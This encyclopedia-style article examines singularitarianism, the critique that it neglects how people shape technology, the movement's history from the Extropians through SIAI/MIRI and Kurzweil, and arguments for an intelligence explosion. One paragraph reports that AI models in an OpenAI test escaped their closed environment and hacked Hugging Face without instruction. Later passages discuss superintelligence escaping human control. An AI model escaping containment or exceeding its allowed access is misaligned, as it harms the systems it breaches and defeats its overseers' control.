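# Singularitarianism and the critique that it ignores how people shape technology

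## What singularitarians believe and what the critique says

Singularitarianism is a movement whose members expect technology to create an intelligence greater than any human's and want to bring that about safely. The name comes from the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually through greater-than-human intelligence, transforms human life beyond prediction. For decades the idea interested mostly science-fiction writers, futurists and a few computer scientists. In 2026 the heads of large technology companies began to apply it to the present. Elon Musk said in January that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in July, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund much the same in October, as Kahn reported in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described the present only as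 "the foothills" of the singularity.

Critics have attacked the idea of a singularity on many grounds. Some say that singularitarians describe at length how technology will change people but neglect how people shape technology. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on which version of the singularity, and which singularitarians, a critic has in mind.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who did much to shape the early movement, was annoyed that people lumped separate ideas together under the word "singularity." In a short essay, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

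Accelerating change, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because technology helps produce more technology. People tend to underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given invention, including human-level AI, will arrive.

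The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean an event horizon, a term from astronomy. As Eden explains in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that light cannot escape, so nobody outside can observe what happens within. On this view, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind. In the strong version, it becomes absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict what a superhuman mind would do would have to be just as clever. Yudkowsky gives the example of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. A person who always knew where it would move could play chess at its level.

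The third school expects an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, ever faster. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase. The argument is that technology has always come from intelligence, so a technology that raises intelligence feeds back into its own source. The strong version of the claim compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led on average to only half of another, the total would be 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds two, and progress would die out. If the average is above one, the total keeps growing until physical limits stop it. By then, the loop would have produced a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

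The three core claims support each other, but the strong claims contradict each other. For example, someone might forecast the technology of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Good's claim implies that progress will leave that curve as soon as machines do the designing, and Vinge's implies that nobody can forecast 2099 at all.

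People still mix these ideas. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", which combines Vinge's image of an event horizon with "takeoff", a term from the intelligence explosion. A year later he predicted that the singularity would be hugely positive, a forecast that Vinge's strong claim rules out. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Kahn, covering the same remark, described the singularity as technological change too fast for humans to keep up with.

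These readings require different evidence. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026. The company has pointed to a boom in new businesses, with incorporations through its service more than doubling and new sign-ups rising by half in a year. These figures are evidence of acceleration, but not of machines redesigning themselves or of the future becoming unknowable. Yudkowsky eventually advised readers of his website to forget the word "singularity" because it had picked up so many unwelcome associations.

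Eden, of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, is more forgiving. He finds that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but he worries about confusion between two scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent, which writers usually present as a danger. In the other, human beings become superintelligent by merging with their technology, which writers usually present as a release from disease and ageing. The difference matters for the critique because enhanced humans would go on making and choosing their technology, whereas superintelligent machines might take over both tasks.

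### Who counts as a singularitarian

Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in the early 1990s for a person who believes that a singularity will come. Plus belonged to the Extropians, adherents of a libertarian form of transhumanism organised around Max More's Extropy Institute. By his own account on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Yudkowsky later asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) then redefined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and works to that end, so believing in a singularity was no longer enough. He put rough numbers on commitment, with 25 per cent for helping when an opportunity turns up, 50 for looking for opportunities, and 80 for planning and creating them. He excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity, such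 as a person hoping to be the first to move her mind into a computer and leave everyone else behind.

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) introduced a milder sense of the word, in which a singularitarian is someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* notes that the word is also used more loosely for anyone who predicts a singularity. The same page reports that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". The activist sense is still in use. Transpolitica's recent book *The Singularity Principles* discusses, among other things, how to make a good singularity more likely than a bad one.

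A believer can think the singularity will come whatever anyone does, but an activist has to think that somebody's efforts affect whether it comes, or at least when it comes or how well it goes. Kurzweil's definition is closest to what the critics describe, since it is about people working out how technology will change their lives and leaves open whether they might change the technology.

Arguments about the movement often refer to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, treats it as a modern form of the Enlightenment's hope that science would lengthen life and reason would remake society.

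Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children or which children are born. In liberal eugenics, parents rather than the state may choose their children's genetic traits.

Some critics think the first programme contains the second. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accuses Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind their concern for AI safety. This charge is about the movement's aims, and either it or the charge about cause and effect could be true without the other.

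### The critique as two causal claims

Critics argue that technology and people shape each other, and they accuse singularitarians of seeing only technology's effect on people. Technology alters how people work, think and live, and might one day alter their bodies and minds directly. But people also decide what to invent, fund and forbid, and what to do with a device once they have it.

Singularitarians accept that people invent technology, and Yudkowsky's own summaries start from human brains as the source of all technology so far, so the critique is wrong if taken literally. The serious version is about the kind of influence people have. Those summaries treat people as a supply of intelligence, which machines may one day exceed. They leave out customers who refuse a product, regulators, trade unions, and investors who back one design over another. Critics argue that such people help to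 decide which machines companies build, for what purpose, and how far those machines spread.

The strength of the critique also depends on which people singularitarians are said to ignore. *Philosophy of Technology* (2019), a scholarly forum, quotes Ralph Waldo Emerson's line that things "are in the saddle, and ride mankind" and asks whether the rider is technology itself, the entrepreneurs and laboratories that make it, or the rest of humanity as its users. An activist singularitarian who wants to build a safe superintelligence pays close attention to the makers, so the charge of neglect is more plausible for users and governments.

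ABC News's report on Altman's announcement includes examples of technology affecting people and of people shaping technology. Days before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that its models, during a test, had escaped their closed environment and, without being told to, hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for material that would help them complete the test. But Anthropic had decided in April not to release a model called Mythos, for fear that people would use it to break through security across the internet, and in June President Trump had signed an order asking AI companies to submit products for government evaluation before a wider release. Both restraints were limited, since by June Anthropic had made an equally powerful model available to some customers, and compliance with the order was voluntary.

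Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how society changes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology shapes society but not the reverse, from a weak form, in which society has some effect on technology but technical momentum is still the main influence. The social construction of technology approach explains a technology's form by the groups that make, use and dispute it. Co-production is the idea that technologies and social orders shape each other as they develop.

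The car, for example, let people live far from their work, so towns spread out and shops moved to their edges. A determinist could tell the whole story that way. Someone interested in social construction would ask why cars have seat belts and catalytic converters, and would find that safety campaigners, legislators and reluctant manufacturers argued over them. Co-production adds that suburbs and family cars shaped each other as they developed. Families in the new suburbs needed cars to get anywhere, so they supported road-building, and manufacturers designed cars for people who drove to work every day.

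Jedlička gives more serious examples, including weapons and the internet, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People also open the door in the first place, by inventing the technology.

Few scholars who study technology and society would now defend the strong form of technological determinism. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) treats its rejection as a starting point for the field. *The Effects of Technology and Innovation on Society* (2013) observes that most theories explicitly reject determinism but help it survive by studying only technology's influence on society. The critique of singularitarianism is strongest when it says that singularitarians neglect how people shape technology, rather than that they deny it. Singularitarians who say that human choices matter have not answered this critique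 if their forecasts would be the same whatever people chose.

Ignoring how people shape technology is not always a mistake, though. A doctor can study what smoking does to the lungs without asking why people smoke. Jedlička, who opposes determinism, grants that it draws attention to hard constraints that will apply whatever society prefers, such as the energy that AI systems need. The omission weakens the singularitarians' argument only where including people's influence would change the conclusion.

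### A forecast, a theory of history or a political stance

Some critics target a forecast. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. To weaken such a forecast, a critic has to show that people's reactions would change the date or prevent the outcome, and that the forecaster left those reactions out. Jedlička, writing about AI risk scenarios rather than singularitarians by name, found a clear example of this omission. In a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, AI systems improve themselves until they reach a singularity, on the assumption that only a shortage of resources disrupts them from outside.

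Torres recalls that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, and soon changed the date to 2025. Both years passed without a singularity, but this supports the critique less than it seems to, because hard engineering problems could explain the misses as well as social resistance could. By Altman's reckoning, the second prediction was also off by only about a year.

Other critics object to a theory of history in which technology follows its own course and society adapts. Kurzweil's smooth curves come close to this theory. The relevant evidence is past cases in which users, firms or governments diverted or stopped a technology, or tried and failed. A successful forecast would not show that the theory is right. Superintelligence might arrive on schedule partly because investors and governments believed the forecast and paid for the machines. The forecast would then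 be self-fulfilling, and the forecaster would still be wrong about the cause.

The complaint can also be political. Carrico contrasts "The Future", onto which futurists project their own narrow fears and wishes, with an open present in which many people with different stakes still have a say. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) objects that people who accept an AI future as inevitable only try to soften or delay its harms. The evidence for this complaint is what singularitarians recommend, whom they expect to decide, and which options they never raise. The early texts contain evidence for both sides. Vinge asked in his 1993 essay whether such progress could be avoided and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive. Yudkowsky's *Principles* describe the singularity as something people make happen rather than as destiny. Yet he also wrote there that "we cannot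 avoid the issue", because sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he left open only which would come first.

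## How the movement formed and what became of it

Yudkowsky was twenty when he published the *Principles* on 1 January 2000. He wanted to give some cohesion to a small group of activists who had recently branched off from the Extropians and still shared much of their outlook.

### The Extropian circle

Max More started the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell two years later. The institute launched a mailing list in 1991 and held its first conferences in 1992, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. The founders used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement.

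A reporter for The Observer (1995) found the Extropians' culture to be a mixture of Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, chaos theory, comic books and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Extropians had T-shirts and a special handshake, and some took more hopeful names. Max More had been Max O'Connor, and the reporter also listed Mark Plus.

They also liked to invent words. In a glossary that More (2001) compiled, "deathism" means glorifying or accepting death, and "disasterbation" means idly imagining catastrophes without asking how likely they are or how to prevent them. Plus contributed "evoluture", the opposite of "creature", for an organism that evolved. Plus coined "singularitarian" in the same year, 1991. The glossary still lacked the word when More posted an update in December 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) replied less than two hours later with an entry that gave both Plus's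 meaning and the activist one.

By 1996, Yudkowsky was trying to separate the singularity from the Extropians. He told fellow enthusiasts to avoid the word "Extropian" where they could, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". His message survives because a poster signing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted it.

### A mailing list for people with brains or money

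In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a separate mailing list for the activists. In its charter, he described three complaints people had about the Extropians' list: its members discussed the remote future rather than what to do now, none of them had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor (Yudkowsky, 1999).

The new list was for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky approved each member himself, and looked for time, brains, influence or money. He thought singularitarians already had plenty of brains and very little money, so he was prepared to let in "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. He hoped the enthusiasts would learn some pragmatism from internet tycoons and pass on some of their own dedication.

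Members could discuss how to bring about a singularity, including business ideas, publicity and research projects, but not whether a given future was desirable in principle, and they could raise ethics only in passing. Yudkowsky called such questions legitimate but sent them back to the Extropians' list.

### The Singularitarian Principles

In an early draft of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky tried to make each principle an exact test of who was a singularitarian, but he had to add so many qualifications that most of the principles stopped being interesting. In the published version, which he revised until April 2001, he kept four principles as a definition and added five describing what members tended to think. People could reject any of the five and still belong.

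The first definitional principle, Singularity, concerns what members expect, which could range from rapid economic growth that ends poverty to the whole planet becoming a computer. Yudkowsky thought these differences should have surprisingly little effect on what members did. The second principle, Activism, requires members to act, which set his singularitarians apart from Plus's. Yudkowsky admitted that, for now, some members' activism might consist of "waiting for something to do".

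Ultratechnology requires members to treat the singularity as a natural event that people cause by technical means. Yudkowsky's test was that pressing a button is technology and chanting a spell is magic. Finally, Globalism requires members to be willing to share the fate of most of humanity. A singularitarian could believe that superintelligence would exterminate the human race, as long as she expected to die too. Yudkowsky included this principle in the definition because he feared that people who wanted a singularity only for themselves would take over the idea, and that others would then be right to call singularitarians Nazis.

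The descriptive principles give the group's hopes and habits:

- **Apotheosis** is the hope of endless life and endless growth for every human being, though Yudkowsky accepted that it might be impossible.
- **Solidarity** is the view that a singularity, as soon as possible, is humanity's best chance of survival. Delay would also condemn people now alive to die of old age. Yudkowsky mentioned that all four of his grandparents were living and that he would like to keep them.
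- **Intelligence** is the belief that people today are probably wrong about the deepest questions, as earlier generations were, and that greater minds could do better.
- **Independence** means that each member pursues the singularity as a personal goal. If all the others died, the last singularitarian would carry on.
- **Nonsuppression** asks members not to obstruct one another's technologies, and reflects the group's libertarian dislike of bans.

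Independence meant that the movement had no official leaders and no formal test of membership. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Alice, who has money, Bob, who has a plan, and Carol, who can write an AI. Alice gives Bob a million dollars and Bob hires Carol, but nobody owes anybody gratitude or obedience, because each is using the others to reach the same goal. He conceded that this was more an ideal than a description of how people behaved. The example also gives a fair idea of whom he expected to matter, since it includes a funder, a planner and a programmer but nobody who will use the AI or have to live with it.

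### The Singularity Institute and the turn to friendly AI

On the day he published the *Principles*, Yudkowsky also announced a strategy, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). It proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to start an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, though he did not think these dates the most likely. He feared that nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule, would soon make possible a war that killed everyone, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline" because he meant to change the future rather than predict it.

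Volunteers around the world would write the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may read and improve. Companies would adopt it because it made their own software cheaper to write and debug, and their competition would improve it further. A nonprofit institute would pay for the prototype and for the final project. Yudkowsky hoped the money would come mainly from Silicon Valley millionaires. He noted that even charities that ask the public for small gifts typically get 80 per cent of their income from a few large donors.

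Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. By September he had declared much of the plan obsolete. He now thought a private team might be able to build a seed AI with fewer resources, so he gave up the open-source project and doubted that he needed the new industry. The revised plan depended on a few researchers and their funders, rather than on the many programmers and paying customers whose wishes would have affected what the AI became under the original plan.

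A more important change came soon afterwards. Yudkowsky had assumed that a superintelligence would be good because it was so intelligent, but by the spring of 2001 he had begun to doubt this. If the assumption is right, speed is nearly all that matters, because each day saved in building a superintelligence would save many of the 150,000 people he said die each day. But if intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, the first superintelligence might use people's atoms for something else, and a team that hurried could lose everything it hoped to gain. In the revised *Principles* he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be highly ethical, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would look like human kindness. That April he released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design an AI whose decisions benefit people.

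The old aim lasted for some time alongside the new one. The *Principles* of April 2001 still call for a singularity as soon as possible. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky listed friendly AI among the institute's subjects but said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the singularity. Three years later, the institute's website still described it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", in a passage quoted by the blogger Nicolas Nova (2004).

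By 2008 Yudkowsky regarded his early haste as a serious error. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later cofounded DeepMind, questioned his new caution in the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Legg expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a small group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose to less careful groups and have no effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not add friendliness to a finished AI, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". He had also noticed other researchers using the threat of competition to justify going ahead without understanding even the basic problems.

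Legg and Yudkowsky were both talking about how people behave as well as how machines work. Legg thought competition from rival laboratories limited how long anyone could wait, and Yudkowsky thought a researcher who kept watching rivals would never see what the problem required.

### Summits, donors and a new name

The Singularity Institute was very small at first. In its May 2004 newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), it sought major donors to match a $10,000 fund for Yudkowsky's research, and volunteers to build a website about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in time for a film that July.

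The institute's fortunes improved after it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the dates and sums. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations of up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the board of advisers. Five years later, Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000. Yudkowsky had been right about where the money would come from, but the amounts were still small enough that a single theft could hurt the institute. In 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803, which was more than the limit of Thiel's first match.

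The institute held the first Singularity Summit, a day of talks by scientists, technologists and futurists, at Stanford University in May 2006. It held one every year through 2012, five in the Bay Area and two in New York. The summits brought the idea to people whom Yudkowsky's vetting would have excluded in 1999.

Other recruits came through Yudkowsky's projects on rationality. In 2009 he set up LessWrong, a website about rational thinking, where many of the institute's visiting fellows first encountered its work. He also wrote a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction about rationality, and at least four of the institute's major donors of 2013 first came across it through that story. By then a person could join Yudkowsky's circle without much prior interest in a singularity.

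The institute's official mission changed along with its methods:

| Period | Stated mission |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a friendly, self-improving AI |
| From 2007 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, build a research community, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
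| From 2013 | Ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

In December 2012 the institute sold the summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its own name so that people would stop confusing the two. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The new name also suited its growing emphasis on technical research, and MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. When it opened a new website in February, MIRI (2013) described a shift away from "movement-building".

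MIRI's founders set out to create a superintelligence themselves. By 2013 their successors were mainly trying to make sure that a superintelligence turned out well, whoever created it, though they kept the option of building one "as necessary". MIRI assured its supporters that the mission "remains the same", which is true only if the comparison leaves out the founders' original goal.

MIRI continued to attract donors after giving up the movement. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, had given it over $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That was more than a hundred times the sum Thiel had offered to match.

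### Kurzweil's popular branch

Kurzweil reached far more people than Yudkowsky. He was connected to the same circle, and in June 2001 he gave the keynote talk at an Extropy Institute conference in San Jose, according to a list on Nanotechnology Now. The talk had the same title as the book he published four years later, *The Singularity Is Near*.

In *Reinventing Humanity*, an article for the World Future Society, Kurzweil (2006) used arithmetic to show why people underestimate future progress. Three steps of ten come to 30 if one adds them, as most people do, but 1,000 if one multiplies them. He expected this progress to let people live as long as they choose.

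In 2009 Kurzweil helped found Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley to prepare future leaders for accelerating change. He did not ask his readers to build a seed AI, and the university was meant to teach people how to respond to new technologies, whereas Yudkowsky's institute aimed to shape one particular technology.

Outsiders often missed the difference. When the science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he thought Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, and the interview went badly. Horgan later admitted the mistake in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he described Yudkowsky as "no one's follower".

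### Whether singularitarianism is a religion

In a 2008 essay, Horgan also described the singularity as a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's name for it, "the rapture for nerds". Some Christians believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Horgan understood the longing for such an escape, but thought scientists and engineers should work on poverty, climate change and nuclear weapons instead.

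The *Principles* contains support for the comparison. Yudkowsky promised the possibility of "life without bound, without end", and wrote that because he was working to end all suffering, he lived without the guilt that other people feel about it. He also anticipated the comparison, insisting under "Ultratechnology" that the singularity is "natural" and "non-mystical" and asking anyone who identified it with Armageddon to keep quiet about it. He did not mind if members had religious motives, as long as those motives did not influence the engineering.

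According to an older version of the Alignment Forum's entry on the movement, other singularitarians have replied that they have no dogma, required mystical beliefs or definitive text, and that unbelievers face no penalty and believers get no special reward. The last point differs from the Rapture because, under the principle of Globalism, whatever happens will happen to everyone, including people who dismissed the idea.

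Kurzweil answers that his forecasts come from data on decades of growth in computing technology. The data are good evidence about computing, but much weaker evidence for his most religious-sounding forecast, that people will live as long as they like.

Yudkowsky cannot use this defence because, as he wrote on his website, the singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". In 2000 his case rested on an argument about what a self-improving mind would do, and he had few working examples. The best he could name was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in game-playing and chip design.

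The comparison with religion is more useful for explaining why people joined than for judging whether they were right. Someone who fears death has a motive to believe in a technology that will abolish it, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not evidence that it is false. Not every religious transhumanist liked the movement. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, Cannon (2016) complained that people assumed he was one whenever he spoke warmly of Moore's law. He is a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, so religion is very unlikely to have put him off.

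### What became of the word

Yudkowsky gave up the word "singularity", and he now considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", including the *Principles* and the *Plan*. Critics who quote the founding document of activist singularitarianism against him are therefore quoting views he has disowned, though it remains good evidence of what the first activists believed. His website was slower to change. On another page, he directed readers to a section headed "Singularity" and apologised in the next sentence for using an obsolete term.

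Some readers were glad that MIRI had dropped "Singularity" from its name. In the comments under *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one wrote that the word had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange first impressions. Kurzweil's success was a major reason. After his book, many people associated the word with exponential curves and merging with machines, so researchers who wanted to discuss the goals of a self-improving AI first had to explain that they meant something else.

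The futurist David Wood still calls himself a singularitarian, and has the word on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he uses the word to mean believing that artificial general intelligence is possible, could arrive within a few decades, and would change human life fundamentally. It also means believing that people will find this intelligence very hard to control once it begins to emerge, and that the results could be terrible or wonderful. Because Wood's definition is a list of beliefs, its form is closer to Plus's definition than to Yudkowsky's.

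In substance, though, Wood agrees with the later Yudkowsky. He gives several reasons to reject the assumption that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical. For example, clever people are often wicked, and an AI's idea of perfect ethics might not include keeping humans alive. He also points out that a company rushing to be first might disable the safeguards that would have let its system refuse a harmful order. In that example, the danger comes from a decision by the machine's builders.

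Kurzweil still uses the word, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeats his predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045. In 2005, many people thought 2029 was far too early, but by late 2026 some experts were forecasting superintelligence before then.

Yudkowsky has moved much further from where he began. As a young man he wanted a singularity by 2005 and opposed even a ban on nanotechnology, though he thought it was the invention most likely to kill everyone. In 2023 he publicly called for a halt to the development of advanced AI, and the following year MIRI set up a team to study how governments could control it. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which urged governments to stop the race to superintelligence by international agreement.

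## How the argument for a coming singularity works

Yudkowsky expected self-improving machines to escape human control, whether he wanted a singularity or feared one. To reach that conclusion, a singularitarian has to argue that technology keeps speeding up (a claim older than the computer), that machines will take over the work of improving machines, and that nobody will stop them.

### From coal to thinking machines

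In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) measured progress by the useful power the world got from coal, which he estimated had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers, which could carry a passenger with 30,000 horsepower in 1905. Halving that figure for each earlier decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He then extended the trend forwards and concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

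Adams wrote that a law of acceleration would not "relax its energy to suit the convenience of man", and that resistance to it was "futile and fatal".

In a 1909 essay, collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Henry Adams tried to work out when the acceleration would end. He divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase of about four. Human thought would then reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921, or in about 2025 if the mechanical phase lasted a century longer. These dates depend on measuring time in years. If it is measured in months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600 months and the electric phase lasts the square root of that, 60 months,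 which is only five years.

The word "singularity" comes from a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. In an obituary, Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled that they had discussed accelerating technology "and changes in the mode of human life", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines or give a mechanism. When Kurzweil (2001) quoted the remark in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he replaced the phrase about human life with an ellipsis, so that the quotation described only technology as accelerating.

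I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines, which would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

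The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats Good's argument as the basic argument for a singularity. But Good did not show how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to design. If each generation took twice as long as the last, for example, the machines would keep improving without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky later described the missing piece as the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a mind gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. He called this an open problem.

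### Why Vinge thought nobody would stop

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: a single computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network could "wake up", people could become closely linked to their computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. Vinge was more confident that it would happen because one route could fail without blocking the others. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030.

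In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, Fisher and Severini (2025) identify three drivers in Vinge's essay: acceleration, machine self-improvement and competition. Acceleration, which Vinge saw mainly in the steady progress of computer hardware, enables people to build a superhuman intelligence. Machines then improve themselves on ever shorter timescales. Competition ensures that nobody stops. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government were terrified of it.

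Vinge had already called the singularity inevitable in 1983, when he considered the exact process "not important". His main addition ten years later was a claim about competition, which concerns people rather than machines. Vinge did consider people, then, but he cast them mostly as rivals and assumed that rivalry would always defeat restraint. He gave them slightly more influence at the end of this argument, where he compared the singularity to an avalanche. People set it off, so they can choose the starting conditions, though they may not know which ones are right.

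He also described what would happen without a singularity. If people never managed to automate the design of better hardware, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. The world would have very powerful computers, none of which ever "woke up", and people would probably remember the period as a golden age and the end of progress.

Fisher and Severini distinguish between people who think that AI will inevitably transform society and people who think it is merely likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the more cautious view in 2009, arguing that radical change depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. He thought both were likely but not certain. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he based his dates on surveys of experts instead of Vinge's or Kurzweil's curves. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys still reflected those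 curves, because many of the experts had probably absorbed singularitarian ideas. In one survey only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised.

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who claims that a singularity is inevitable must be certain that machines can be intelligent, that very long historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They add that if the AI needed for a singularity does become inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

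### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil tried to show that technological progress accelerates according to a law. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then rapid, and finally levels off as engineers exhaust the method. In 2001, for example, he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, because transistors would by then be only a few atoms wide. But he argued that when one method runs out, engineers switch to another, as computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. In his view, each new S-curve starts where the last one flattens and climbs more steeply, so overall progress remains exponential.

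Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 bought on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He believed that technology in general followed the same pattern, and forecast that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the 2001 rate.

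He backed up the chart with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N total spending on computing. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, because better knowledge makes better computers. He also assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing people do, which is N × V, because engineers use computers to design computers. Together these give

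dW/dt = k × N × W

where k is a constant. If spending stays the same, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, knowledge grows as a double exponential, which means that the rate of exponential growth also rises exponentially. (The solution Kurzweil printed actually rises more slowly than that, but his equations do imply a double exponential.)

In the model, N is the amount spent on computers, which depends on decisions by investors, governments and customers. But Kurzweil assumed that N grows at a steady exponential rate. If investors lost interest, the model's growth would slow for a reason the model does not include.

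Kurzweil was aware that people produced the trends in his data. He wrote that every point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he found it remarkable that such smooth trends came out of the confusion. Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, had suggested a simpler explanation, that Moore's law might be only "a set of industry expectations and goals", in which case companies could end the trend by changing their goals. Kurzweil preferred to see it as one case of a general law of evolution, which he traced back to the first living cells. On that view, one company's change of mind would make little difference because others would carry on.

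### How growth can reach infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value. For example, 1 divided by a positive number x grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and has no value when x is zero. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in the technological singularity, the function is the rate of progress.

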